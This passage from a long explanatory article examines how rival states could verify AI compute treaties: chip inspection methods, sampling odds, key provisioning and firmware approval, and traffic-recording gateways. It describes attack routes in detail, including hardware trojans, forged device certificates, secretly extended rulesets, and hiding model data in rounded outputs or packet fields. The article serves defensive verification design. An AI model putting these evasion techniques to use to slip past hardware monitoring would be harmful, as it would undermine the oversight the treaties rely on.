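Each pixel in Huang's pictures covers between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometres. That is enough to count memories and other large blocks, and to measure a memory to within a few rows. But a logic gate at 28 nm is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, less than one pixel, so the method would miss A2's extra gate, Dorschel and colleagues' swapped cells, and any change in doping.

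Huang proposes combining infrared images of the chip with a self-test that would force small trojans to be larger. The chip would mix data from its normal operation into a checksum, and a trojan that interfered with the result would need extra circuitry to fake the correct checksum. Huang estimates that at 28 nm, a few bits of data would force the attacker to add several square micrometres of logic, which should change how that part of the chip reflects infrared light. The estimate is rough, and a trojan whose gates are spread thinly across the chip might still escape notice.

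| Method | Finest detail | Area and time | Does the chip survive? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back | A few nanometres | 1 to 2 square millimetres in one to two days | No | Changes to wiring or doping; look-alike cells |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm | A sample under 5 micrometres wide in 40 hours | No | Doping changes; anything outside the sample |
| X-ray laminography | 18.9 nm | A 40-micrometre circle in two days | The die does, outside its package | Doping changes; anything outside the circle |
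| NIST's laboratory X-ray scanner | 75 to 80 nm | 25 by 10 micrometres in 10 hours | No | Doping changes; smaller features; anything outside the region |
| Infrared camera | 1 to 2 micrometres | A whole chip in minutes | Yes, on its circuit board | Single gates; doping changes; swapped cells |

Unlike the other methods, infrared inspection lets the auditor check the very chip that will be used. Huang also points out that someone could swap a chip on its way to or from a distant laboratory. A guarantee processor would sit inside a secure enclosure, so inspectors would probably have to photograph it before the enclosure was sealed.

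### What the layout adds

The red-team experiment also shows how little an auditor can learn without a layout. Nobody had altered the chips, so comparing them with others of the same design would have revealed none of the 40 changes. Comparison would also miss a trojan that a foundry put in the masks, because every chip would contain it. Comparing chips can expose a few odd ones in a batch, but it can't show that the whole batch is wrong. Outsiders who take OpenTitan chips out of Chromebooks can only compare them with each other, since Nuvoton's layout is not public.

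An auditor may not need the entire layout. Puschner and colleagues released reduced layout files with their images, and their software worked mainly from the name and position of each cell. A foundry might agree to share that information while keeping its cell drawings secret. But the software took its reference image of each cell type from the chip itself, so if the foundry had altered every copy of a cell in the same way, the copies would still have matched the reference.

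Reference patterns from outside the chip would solve this problem. Dorschel and colleagues note that an auditor with access to a PDK could take the via patterns directly from it. With an open PDK such as IHP's, each state could produce its own reference patterns without asking the foundry or relying on a sample chip.

Inspectors can also use the layout to decide where to look. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, an AI agent recently steered an X-ray beam to find the boundary between two regions of a chip. Visiting researchers often spend much of their limited time at such facilities finding the feature they want to study, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026). With a layout, inspectors could go straight to the circuit that checks signatures or stores keys. They should also scan some randomly chosen regions, because an attacker would know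 which circuits inspectors were likely to examine most closely.

### Overseeing the factory

Since inspection is slow and usually destructive, most guarantee processors would go into service without a detailed examination. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose oversight of the whole production process, by an international body, the main member states, or both. A chip would pass through several safeguards:

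1. Where feasible, the factory's machines would be locked to the agreed design, and a representative of the international body would have to authorise any other.
2. Inspectors from each major bloc would be on site at all times, along with cameras, strict access controls and background checks on staff.
3. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen testing facilities, and every chip would undergo automated tests by someone other than its manufacturer.
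4. Devices would travel between facilities in packaging that reveals tampering.
5. About one finished device in 1,000 would undergo much more extensive testing. Testers would feed it unusual inputs, try to trigger its tamper response, and image the chip in detail.
6. Each customer would receive a random selection of the remaining devices.

An attacker would have to get past all of these safeguards. For example, someone who altered several machines without the inspectors noticing would also have to corrupt the random allocation so that the altered chips went to a complicit tester. Aarne and Petrie think this would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips, and that an attacker would probably find it easier to tamper with devices after production. They want the process to be public, with rewards for finding weaknesses and regular attempts by intelligence agencies to defeat it.

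The locks are the least certain part of the plan. A machine might be able to recognise an approved mask, but someone could still alter a chip at a later step, such as doping. Both sides would also have to trust the machines' makers to build and maintain the locks. Random allocation is simpler and should be easier for both sides to check.

### The odds of catching an altered chip

Suppose that inspectors sample a fraction *p* of all devices at random, and that *n* of the devices contain a trojan. Each altered device escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of sampling at least one is:

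1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an auditor samples one device in 1,000 at random and 1,000 devices have been altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If only 10 devices have been altered, the chance is about 1 percent.

If detailed testing detects only a fraction *q* of the altered devices it examines, *p* becomes *pq* in the formula. The third column below uses *q* = 0.5.

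| Altered devices | Chance of catching one, if 1 in 1,000 is sampled | The same, if testing finds only half | Share of all devices to sample for a 95 percent chance, with perfect testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.03% |

Half is a plausible figure for a hard case, since the 2023 blue team found three of the six replaced cells at 28 nm. But the third column also assumes that detection on one chip is independent of detection on the next. If every altered chip has the same trojan, the inspectors may be able to see it in all of them or in none. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that their method can detect the trojan. If 1,000 devices are altered, the chance of catching any is then half of 63 percent, or about 32 percent, and it cannot exceed 50 percent however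 many devices they sample. In that case, using several different inspection methods would help more than using one method on more chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices, but this makes trojans that only imaging can reveal much harder to catch. If inspectors image a tenth of the sample, or one device in 10,000 overall, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices falls from 63 to about 10 percent.

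Imaging every chip in a sample of one in 1,000 might be feasible. For a production run of a million guarantee processors of 10 square millimetres each, that sample would be 1,000 chips. At the speed of the 28 nm test, photographing the lowest layer of each would keep about 43 electron microscopes busy for a year. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 10 altered chips, inspectors would need to sample 26 percent of the run, which would take about 11,000 microscopes running for a year and destroy every chip sampled.

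Random allocation improves these odds when a state wants altered devices for its own data centres. A state that receives a fifth of all devices has to get about 5,000 altered ones through production to end up with 1,000. Inspectors have an over 99 percent chance of sampling at least one of those 5,000.

The number of altered devices also depends on the method of attack. A change to the masks usually affects hundreds or thousands of small chips at once, so sampling works fairly well against it. An attacker who swaps finished devices can replace as few as one. Tamper-evident packaging and an infrared photograph of every device would work better than sampling against such a swap, though the photograph would expose only a replacement that looked noticeably different.

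### How many altered chips would break the agreement?

A secret training run takes many compromised devices, but stealing a powerful model may take just one. Aarne and Petrie place forbidden uses of an existing model between these two, since a few devices are enough to run or fine-tune it, though only on a small scale.

Sampling therefore suits a limit on training best. In the earlier example of a limit of 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 H100 accelerators would need two months to reach the limit, even at their theoretical peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. If each accelerator had its own guarantee processor, the cheating state would need about 10,000 altered devices, and inspectors who sampled one in 1,000 would almost certainly pick at least one of them. With only 1,000 altered devices, the chance would be 63 percent, which might still deter a state that expected serious consequences if it were caught.

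Inspectors are less likely to find an altered device if one guarantee processor monitors a whole rack, as might be necessary with Nvidia's NVL72. For 10,000 accelerators in racks of 72, the state would need to alter only 139 devices, and if inspectors sampled one device in 1,000, their chance of picking at least one altered device would drop to 13 percent. They could bring that chance back up to 95 percent by sampling about 2 percent of the devices. This would still destroy fewer devices than sampling one in 1,000 when every accelerator has its own, because there would be 72 times fewer devices in total.

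Destructive sampling is not a realistic way to protect an agreement that a single altered device could break. If a state feared that a rival had planted one altered device among its own to leak its most valuable model, it would have to destroy 95 percent of its devices to have a 95 percent chance of finding the altered one. It would be better off designing its data centre so that no single device could send the model out.

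## Who holds the keys and approves the updates?

Even if inspectors establish that every guarantee processor leaving a factory matches the published layout, someone who copies a chip's key could forge its statements. The Verifier could then receive a correctly signed statement that a training run stayed below the limit, sent from an ordinary laptop.

An impostor may not need a copied key. The Verifier accepts a device's key because it has a certificate, and whoever issues the certificates can create a new key on a laptop and certify it. Inspectors would then have no altered chip to find. Flashbots points out that a trojan has to exist physically in the silicon, whereas a compromised key may leave no trace.

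Users of today's trusted hardware mostly assume this problem doesn't exist. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists their assumptions, including that nobody, not even the manufacturer, knows a chip's root key. A state would have good reason to reject that assumption if a rival hosted the manufacturer.

### From the factory to a signed statement

OpenTitan's documents describe how a chip acquires its identity. They distinguish the Silicon Creator, the company or group of companies that makes the chip and gives it its first identity, from the Silicon Owner, who signs the software it runs. The main steps are:

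1. Before manufacture, the Creator builds a secret constant into the chip's gates.
2. At wafer test, a machine gives each chip an identifier. In the flow described in OpenTitan's *Provisioning System*, the chip also receives a 256-bit authentication secret.
3. After packaging, the chip generates its own root key or receives one from a provisioning appliance, a server with a hardware security module.
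4. The chip derives a key pair, called the Creator Identity, from the root key and several other values.
5. The chip exports the public half, using the secret from step 2 to show where it came from. The appliance checks this and signs a certificate with the Creator's key.
6. When an owner takes over, the chip generates a new secret and derives an Owner Identity from it. The Creator Identity key signs a certificate for the Owner Identity.
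7. The Owner Identity key certifies an attestation key, which signs the statements the Verifier receives.

The Verifier follows these signatures back to the Creator. An attacker could create an impostor at most of the steps:

| Stage | How the attack would work | Who could attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Copy the authentication secret and use it to get a certificate for a key made elsewhere | Wafer-test staff, probably with help at the packaging firm |
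| Root key | Keep a copy of an injected key, or make the chip's random numbers predictable | The appliance's operator, the chip's designers or the foundry |
| Creator certificate | Certify a key that belongs to no chip | Whoever controls the Creator's signing key |
| List of genuine devices | Add a false certificate, or hide the fact that one has been revoked | The operator of the device registry |
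| Owner certificate | Use a copied Creator Identity key to certify a false Owner Identity | Anyone with the copied key |
| Attestation | Copy the attestation key, or run software that signs false statements | Whoever signs the owner's software |

The wafer-test attack is presumably why OpenTitan's designers assume that the foundry and the packaging firm will not collude. A successful attack could also last a long time, because OpenTitan sets the Creator Identity certificate to expire at the end of the year 9999. The Creator would have to discover and revoke the false certificate to end the attack.

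Step 4 uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives its inputs, which in simplified form are:

Creator root key = F(root key, gate constant, boot code hash, life-cycle state, identifier, settings)

Software can read the identifier, and an attacker could work out most of the other values from the published code and the production settings. The gate constant is secret, but it is the same in every chip made from a given layout, and the foundry has that layout. Publishing a treaty chip's layout would reveal the constant to everyone, so the chip's identity would depend almost entirely on the root key.

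The Creator also signs the second stage of boot code, which handles the Creator Identity's private key and must erase it before the owner's software starts. A dishonest Creator could sign a version that leaks the key instead, even if the key was generated on the chip.

### What happens when a chip changes hands

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes how an owner can pass a chip on without sharing secrets. The current owner first sends a signed command to unlock the chip. The next owner supplies public keys, which either the previous owner or the Creator signs. The chip checks that signature, generates a new owner secret, and disables the previous owner's keys once the new owner's software has started successfully. The Creator can approve a new owner for an unlocked chip but can't unlock one that somebody owns, so it could not use this procedure to seize a device in a rival's data centre.

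In a treaty, the bigger danger is the legitimate owner. If the Prover owned the chip in this sense, it could sign software that reports false counts. A Verifier that checked the software's hash should notice. But OpenTitan also lets owners certify their chips through their own certificate authority, and a Verifier that relied on that authority would be trusting certificates the Prover controls.

Treaty devices could instead use OpenTitan's fixed-owner option, which disables ownership transfers. The keys for checking the owner's software are then part of the second-stage boot code, so whoever signs that code decides whose software the chip accepts.

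### Making impostors harder to create

If the chip generates its own root key, the appliance can't keep a copy. OpenTitan supports this, though a security module can produce secrets much faster than the chip can. Flashbots suggests storing the key in memory that only the random number generator can write to, and creating the key only once inspectors or the operator have the chip, so that nobody who handled the chip earlier could have stolen the key. The Verifier would still have to trust whoever issues the certificate, as well as the generator, whose noise source in OpenTitan is in the closed analog block.

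A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences, so the chip need not store the key while switched off. Ideally, no factory can make two chips with the same key, and any attempt to read the structure destroys it. Both are physical claims that need testing, and a foundry might alter the doping to make the keys easier to guess. Flashbots recommend combining a PUF with a random number generator, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Neither prevents an issuer from certifying a key that was generated outside the chip, for example on a laptop.

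The Verifier could require certificates from several parties. The Open Compute Project has a draft specification for devices that hold certificates from several issuers at once. If a data-centre operator issues its own certificates, it no longer has to worry that someone will later steal the vendor's signing key. But the operator normally relies on the vendor's certificate to decide that a device is genuine before certifying it. If two states relied on the same fraudulent vendor certificate, both would certify the impostor device.

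The vendor might also know the secret behind a key that someone else certifies. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* (Trippel, Munjal and colleagues) describes an arrangement in which a vendor making chips for a particular customer loads each chip's secret and collects the certificate request, and the customer signs the certificate when the chip arrives. Caliptra lets the customer add up to 32 bytes of randomness after delivery, so a thief who had only the factory secret could not derive the resulting key. This protects an operator from its supplier, but it protects a Verifier less well if the operator is the Prover, because the Prover would know the randomness it added and could combine it with the vendor's secret.

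Inspectors from both states could watch the keys being created. Each side would read the public key directly from every chip, add it to its own list and sign a certificate for it. The Verifier would accept only keys that both states had certified. If the factory made 100,000 chips and the list had 100,001 keys, the inspectors would know something was wrong. They would still have to trust that the chips kept their private keys secret and that nobody swapped a chip between the inspection and the reading of its key.

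The states would also need to link their physical inspections to the keys. Flashbots proposes registering each chip's public key before assigning the chip at random to an inspector, who publishes a signed report on it. This works best if the chip survives the inspection. If the inspector has to destroy it, the images may show a trojan, but it is hard to prove which chip they came from, and someone could use false images to frame a manufacturer.

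Flashbots also suggest sending each device a random challenge every few minutes or hours, since an attacker who took a chip apart to extract its key would probably miss one. This would not detect an impostor using a key copied at the factory, who could answer every challenge on time.

### Who can change the rules

Even a genuine device with a secret key is only as trustworthy as its firmware. Baker and colleagues note that hardware designers normally have the authority to sign updates, and that a treaty would have to prevent them from abusing that authority.

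Aarne and Petrie would divide this authority among a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs. The factory would load their public keys into each guarantee processor. The basic arrangement has three parts:

- Every approver must sign each new ruleset, which takes the form of a firmware update.
- Each ruleset expires after a set period, such as three months. If the owner hasn't installed a new one by then, the device locks down.
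- A fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current ruleset.

OpenTitan would need changes to require several signatures, because its documented procedure accepts software signed by the chip's one current owner. The check would have to begin in the read-only boot code, because if it began in the second stage, the Creator could sign a replacement second stage without it. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that the factory now writes the secure boot keys into one-time-programmable memory. Inspectors would therefore have to check those keys, as well as the published boot code, to find out whose signatures a chip accepts.

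Requiring every approver's signature prevents the rest from writing rules aimed at one approver. It also means the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers strengthens both effects and slows decisions.

Rulesets have expiry dates so that everyone has to install the new ones. Without them, a state could keep using the old rules after its rivals had installed stricter ones. But if a new ruleset needs every approver's signature and nobody can extend the old one, a single approver can shut down everyone's devices by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because those chips would keep working while its rivals' chips locked.

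Letting a majority extend the ruleset only partly solves this. With three approvers, any two could extend it without the third, but any two could also refuse to extend it until the third met their demands. Refusing would lock their own devices too, which makes the threat less credible unless they had a way around the controls.

Letting any one approver extend the ruleset would end this kind of blackmail but make cheating easier. A state could sign a stricter ruleset in public, then secretly extend the old one for some of its data centres. Devices there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

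The number of signatures needed for an extension is therefore a trade-off. If *m* of *n* approvers can extend a ruleset, *m* of them can secretly keep the old rules in force, and *n* − *m* + 1 can shut down everyone's devices by refusing to sign. These two numbers add to *n* + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. The table shows how many of five states would have to work together under different arrangements.

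| Arrangement | To block new rules | To impose new rules | To let all devices lock | To keep old rules alive secretly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sign, no extensions | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| All five sign, any one can extend | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All five sign, any three can extend | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Any four sign new rules or renewals | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The last row is an example of *k*-of-*n* voting, in which an update needs *k* of the *n* available votes. Any four states can impose new rules on the fifth. The rules could slow down a type of chip that only the fifth state uses, or require it to share its technology. A state can block an update alone only if it holds more than *n* − *k* votes. For example, if two major states have three votes each, smaller states share four, and an update needs eight of the ten, either major state can block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist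 on something like this, which would in effect make them approvers.

Some states might prefer to let a large majority overrule one member, since this could prevent a single state from becoming too powerful. They would be more likely to agree to this rule if none of them knew which state would be overruled.

Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to lower the stakes. A device whose ruleset expired could fall back on permanent basic rules that still allowed small computations, although this would be technically very difficult in early versions. Updates could also be voluntary, so that owners install only those that give them more freedom. This would prevent abusive new restrictions, but also restrictions that everyone later comes to see as necessary. To stop secret extensions, approvers could keep their signing keys in guarantee processors that number every signature and refuse to sign conflicting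 rulesets. Nobody has yet worked out the details.

Devices that only verify don't need to lock. The Prover could report which ruleset each device was running, and the Verifier could object to an old one. The Verifier would still have to worry about devices that the Prover claimed to have lost in transit, which could be running old rules in a secret data centre.

### Does the signed file match its source code?

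Approvers would read a ruleset's source code, but the devices would run a compiled file. As with layouts, each approver should therefore compile the source independently and sign the file only if its hash matches that of their own build. If each ruleset lasts three months, approvers might have to do this four times a year.

The Verifier also needs reproducible builds. A device's attestation includes a hash of its firmware, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that without a reproducible build, the Verifier can tell only that the device is running some fixed piece of software. If anyone can rebuild the firmware from public source code, one honest person can expose a substitution by getting a different hash. Thompson's attack is a reason for the approvers to build their compilers independently too.

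The Prover's own training code is harder to handle, because the Verifier may not be allowed to see it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides work out the expected hash together by simulating a compliant start-up inside a trusted execution environment. But if that environment runs on a commercial chip, both sides have to trust the chip's maker.

### The closed code in commercial processors

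Trask and colleagues show what attestation can do on commercial hardware. They tested Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts inside an Nvidia H100 trusted execution environment. The evaluators never saw the model's weights, and Google never saw the prompts. Before releasing any data, each side could check a signed report on the software. The report included a random number which that side had supplied, to show that the report was new.

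They could not rebuild all of that software. The lowest layers are the main processor's microcode, which controls how it carries out some instructions, and the firmware of its security processor. Both are closed, so users have to trust AMD or Intel. A Verifier can reject old versions, because the version numbers affect the key that signs the report, but it can't find out what an accepted version does.

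Trask and colleagues argue that the closed layer requires only limited trust, because it is the same for every customer and a cloud company can't alter it to spy on one of them. The guarantees fail only if the cloud company and the hardware manufacturer work together, which most customers can reasonably consider unlikely. But a Chinese inspector checking an American data centre full of American processors could not reasonably assume this, because the US government might be able to compel both companies to cooperate.

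The approval rules for a guarantee processor cover only that processor's firmware. The manufacturers of the server's processor and accelerator would still sign updates for their own chips. Unless the treaty covered those updates too, a manufacturer could change how the monitored hardware behaved without any approver's signature.

The Prover's physical access to the machines makes the problem worse. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted execution environments mainly protect against malicious software, and that newer server versions trade some resistance to physical attack for speed.

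## Can rivals verify an agreement without trusting any single chip?

Nuclear inspectors faced an earlier version of this problem. They could confirm that an object was a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets of its design, so the state that owned it (the host) would not let them see the data. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* gives this difficulty as one reason why past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly dealt with missiles and bombers instead of warheads.

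One proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it and shows only "pass" or "fail". *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that such a device has to satisfy both sides. In certification, the host makes sure the device can't leak secrets. In authentication, the inspector makes sure the result comes from a real measurement and the host can't change it with a hidden switch. These aims conflict. The inspector may want to examine the device after using it, but that is when the host has most reason to keep it, because it has just handled secret data.

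By 2019, after about thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a device that met both requirements. Most prototypes were complicated. One used five computers, and another ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser's first attempt, in 2015, ran open-source software on a commercial board, but the board's processor and circuit were proprietary.

For their second attempt, they used an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. The device counts about 262,000 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with a template from a trusted reference warhead:

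χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the measured count in range i, and Tᵢ is the count in the template. A low total means the object matches the template. Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory radiation sources in place of warheads, and made the "invalid" object by adding a weak second source. The device clearly distinguished the two in 150 measurements of each. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection.

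Old electronics have two advantages for verification. A simple 1970s computer has little room for a hidden function, and nobody at the time could plausibly have planted a backdoor for a device that other people would design forty years later. Enthusiasts have also photographed the 6502 processor and reconstructed its whole circuit, so its design is in effect open even though its makers never published it.

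The argument from age works only if the chip really is old. A company still makes the 6502, and a state could produce a counterfeit with a trojan in it. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's age or compare it with the known circuit using X-rays. Their device also needs newer parts to power and read the detector.

A vintage processor would be far too slow for an AI data centre. The vintage Apple computer takes about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray as a single byte, so it can record at most 20,000 bytes per second. A modern network card carries five million times as much data per second.

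### Processors from rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A bloc that hid a trojan in its own chip would gain little, because the other chip would not produce the same false output. Other countries could also rely on the device if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

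However, either chip in this arrangement can stop the accelerator by giving a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. It would then take two bad chips to forge or block a result. Rival states would therefore have to agree on a third manufacturer that neither expected to side with the other. Petrie and Aarne also warn that adding manufacturers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the accelerator.

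Both sides still have to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. In their example, duplicating the components raises the cost of security from 5 percent of the AI chip's cost to 10 percent. They do not work out how to connect the processors.

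A device that only verifies might not need a shared comparison circuit. Each processor could sign its report with its own key, and the Verifier could accept only matching pairs. The Prover would then need some assurance that the rival's chip wasn't hiding stolen data in its signatures or in the timing of its reports.

Matching outputs don't show that the inputs were genuine. If the accelerator sends false data to two uncompromised processors, both will produce the same false result. Their outputs will also match if the shared specification contains a mistake.

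### Chips that receive their circuit after delivery

An FPGA is a chip with a grid of general-purpose logic blocks, which the user connects into a particular circuit by loading a configuration file. Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs for some or all of a guarantee processor's work, because anyone could audit a public configuration. The regular grid might also make physical changes easier to spot.

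The main advantage of an FPGA is that its manufacturer doesn't know where each part of the circuit will go. A foundry that wanted to corrupt the signature check in an ordinary chip could find it in the layout. With an FPGA, the two states could choose at random among many equivalent configurations after the chips arrived, so a trojan that altered one logic block would probably miss its target. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, also favour FPGAs for this reason, but note that some features, such as the input and output connections, have fixed locations.

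An attacker could concentrate on those fixed parts. The circuit that loads the configuration is an especially good target, because a trojan there could change the design as it loads. The states would also have to check that the configuration file matched the published source code, which is difficult if only the vendor's software can produce the file. Kütt and Glaser's 2015 device had this problem because its configuration file was proprietary, although its FPGA modules were open source.

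FPGAs are much faster than today's fully open chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that twelve hashing circuits on a mid-range FPGA could process about 410 gigabits per second and use 13 percent of its logic. A simple hashing circuit at Basilisk's clock speed would handle about half a gigabit per second. The FPGA costs about $4,000 or less. Stock exchanges and military networks already use FPGA-based equipment, although it usually has to satisfy only one owner.

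The states would therefore choose between a slow chip they could inspect almost completely and a fast one whose maker they had to trust to some extent. They would need less trust if they bought FPGAs from rival countries and compared their outputs.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposes another way to combine a trusted slow chip with an untrusted fast one. (An ASIC is a chip made for a specific task.) The fast chip performs a computation and produces a proof that the result is correct. The slow chip, made in an older factory that the chip's owner trusts, checks the proof. This is worthwhile only if checking the proof takes less effort than running the computation on the slow chip.

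Matrix multiplication shows how checking can be cheaper. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result as C. Each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. The checker can use a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s:

1. After the accelerator has committed to C, the checker picks a list of 10,000 random numbers, r.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the answer.
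3. It multiplies C by r and compares the two final lists.

The lists are identical if C is correct and almost certainly differ if even one number in C is wrong. When each random number can take a million values, a wrong C has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Computing C takes a trillion multiplications, but the test takes only 300 million.

Even this test would be slow on Basilisk. If the numbers in A and B take one byte each and those in C take four, receiving all three tables over its link to other chips would take about eight seconds. An H100 could compute nearly 8,000 such products in that time. Still, each test covers 100 million results, whereas rechecking them individually would cover only about 30,000 in eight seconds.

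Wahby and colleagues' system, Zebra, uses a more general kind of proof, in which the slow, trusted chip sends random challenges and the fast, untrusted chip has to give consistent answers. They considered pairing a trusted 350 nm chip with an untrusted 7 nm one, and found that for some computations the pair performed at least as well as the trusted chip would have alone. However, the fast chip must do much more work than the original computation requires, and the method suits exact arithmetic. Accelerators usually round their results, so a checker would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might be able to hide something in them.

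The Verifier has to trust the slow chip and its random numbers. The slow chip could come from the Verifier's own factory, or it could be an open 130 nm chip that both sides have inspected. Neither side has to trust the fast chip to calculate correctly. But a valid proof doesn't show that the fast chip kept the data secret or did no other work. A developer could prove every step of a permitted training run and still carry out a forbidden one on other accelerators.

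### Recording everything that leaves the data centre

Cankaya and colleagues avoid examining the accelerators at all. Their proposed Secure Gateway Device records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A developer could still run a secret computation inside, but would find it hard to get the results out without leaving a record. Outgoing traffic would pass through the device as follows:

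1. A component called an active warden overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message. For example, someone could send one bit per connection by choosing port number 5000 or 5001, so the warden replaces the port number.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
3. The Verifier's hash processor computes a hash of the packets' contents and sends only the hash to the Verifier.
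4. The Prover stores the contents. The Verifier later picks some hashes, and the Prover sends the corresponding data to a separate verification facility.
5. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that the output has the same hash.

The Verifier doesn't need to check every record. If the Prover has misreported one record in every 1,000, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96 percent chance of finding a misreported one.

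In step 3, the rival's processor handles the Prover's unencrypted data and could leak it. The device therefore sends the hashes through an optical splitter, a passive component that divides the light in a fibre, so that the Prover receives an identical copy. The Prover can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. It also controls a component that evens out the timing of the hashes, and the Verifier uses another splitter to check that this component hasn't changed the hashes themselves. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop either side from using a monitoring fibre to interfere with the other's signal.

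Some of the values that the warden overwrites have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. But if one side chose them, it could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore generate them together:

1. Each side's machine picks a random number and sends the other a commitment to it, such as a hash.
2. Both machines reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
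3. They combine the numbers bit by bit with XOR. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. Without the commitments, whichever side revealed its number last could choose the result. Both sides can then watch the output to check that the warden uses the agreed values.

The device contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Each side relies on its own electronics and on the splitters and isolators, which are much easier to inspect than a chip. The Verifier's hash processor could store some of the data it handles, so the Prover would presumably never let that processor leave the building, much as a host might keep an information barrier after a warhead inspection.

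### What the gateway leaves unsolved

The gateway must be the only way for information to leave the data centre. Both sides would have to monitor the building for hidden radios and for signals sent through power lines or heat. Cankaya and colleagues leave this monitoring and the design of the verification facility to others.

The facility brings back the problem of trusting chips, because it has to repeat AI computations on the Prover's private data. It could use the same type of accelerator as the Prover without trusting it, if similar gateways controlled everything that entered and left. It could also simulate the accelerator in software, but that would probably be much slower.

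A developer could also hide data in a model's answers. Rounding can slightly change the output when a verifier repeats a computation, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data in each token (a word or piece of a word). In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures at chosen moments would leak only about a kilobit per day. Software that gives exactly the same output every time could prevent most of the leakage through answers, and AI developers have made progress on this.

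Hashes can reveal information too. A language model chooses each token from a list of perhaps 200,000. If the device hashed each token separately, the Verifier could compute the hash of every possible token in advance and use those hashes to read the Prover's traffic. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. They also estimate that storing a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 accelerators would cost at most €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. These figures exclude the verification facility and building monitoring, which could easily cost more than the device.

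Nobody has built the full device. The team's software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built wardens that work at that speed, so closing the gap is probably an engineering problem. Security specialists would still have to try to defeat the complete system. The design also does little to stop hidden messages from entering the data centre, and a developer could use a forbidden model inside without sending it out. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the internal network, which would record some of the computation.

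### Building the devices jointly

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally for putting new verification functions outside the AI chip. On-chip mechanisms have the advantage of being close to the computation and hard to remove. But adding one might need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI computing power.

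The bigger obstacle is proving that the new mechanism does nothing beyond its intended function. Imaging a whole leading-edge chip would destroy it, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two such chips are identical. A state could therefore take dozens apart and still not be sure about the ones in use. Watching the factory make the chips would expose valuable trade secrets.

Off-chip devices can often use older, simpler chips. Rival states could make these together at a mature node, with both sides watching, or inspect them afterwards. Harack and colleagues think some devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. They compare this to the work American and Soviet teams did together on nuclear verification equipment during the Cold War.

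This estimate seems most realistic for slow devices. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring power use, heat and sound to check a data centre's declarations, and a jointly made 130 nm chip could easily process such readings. But the Prover would have to limit their detail, because someone who can measure an accelerator's power 1,000 times per second may be able to extract data from it. Total consumption over longer periods reveals much less.

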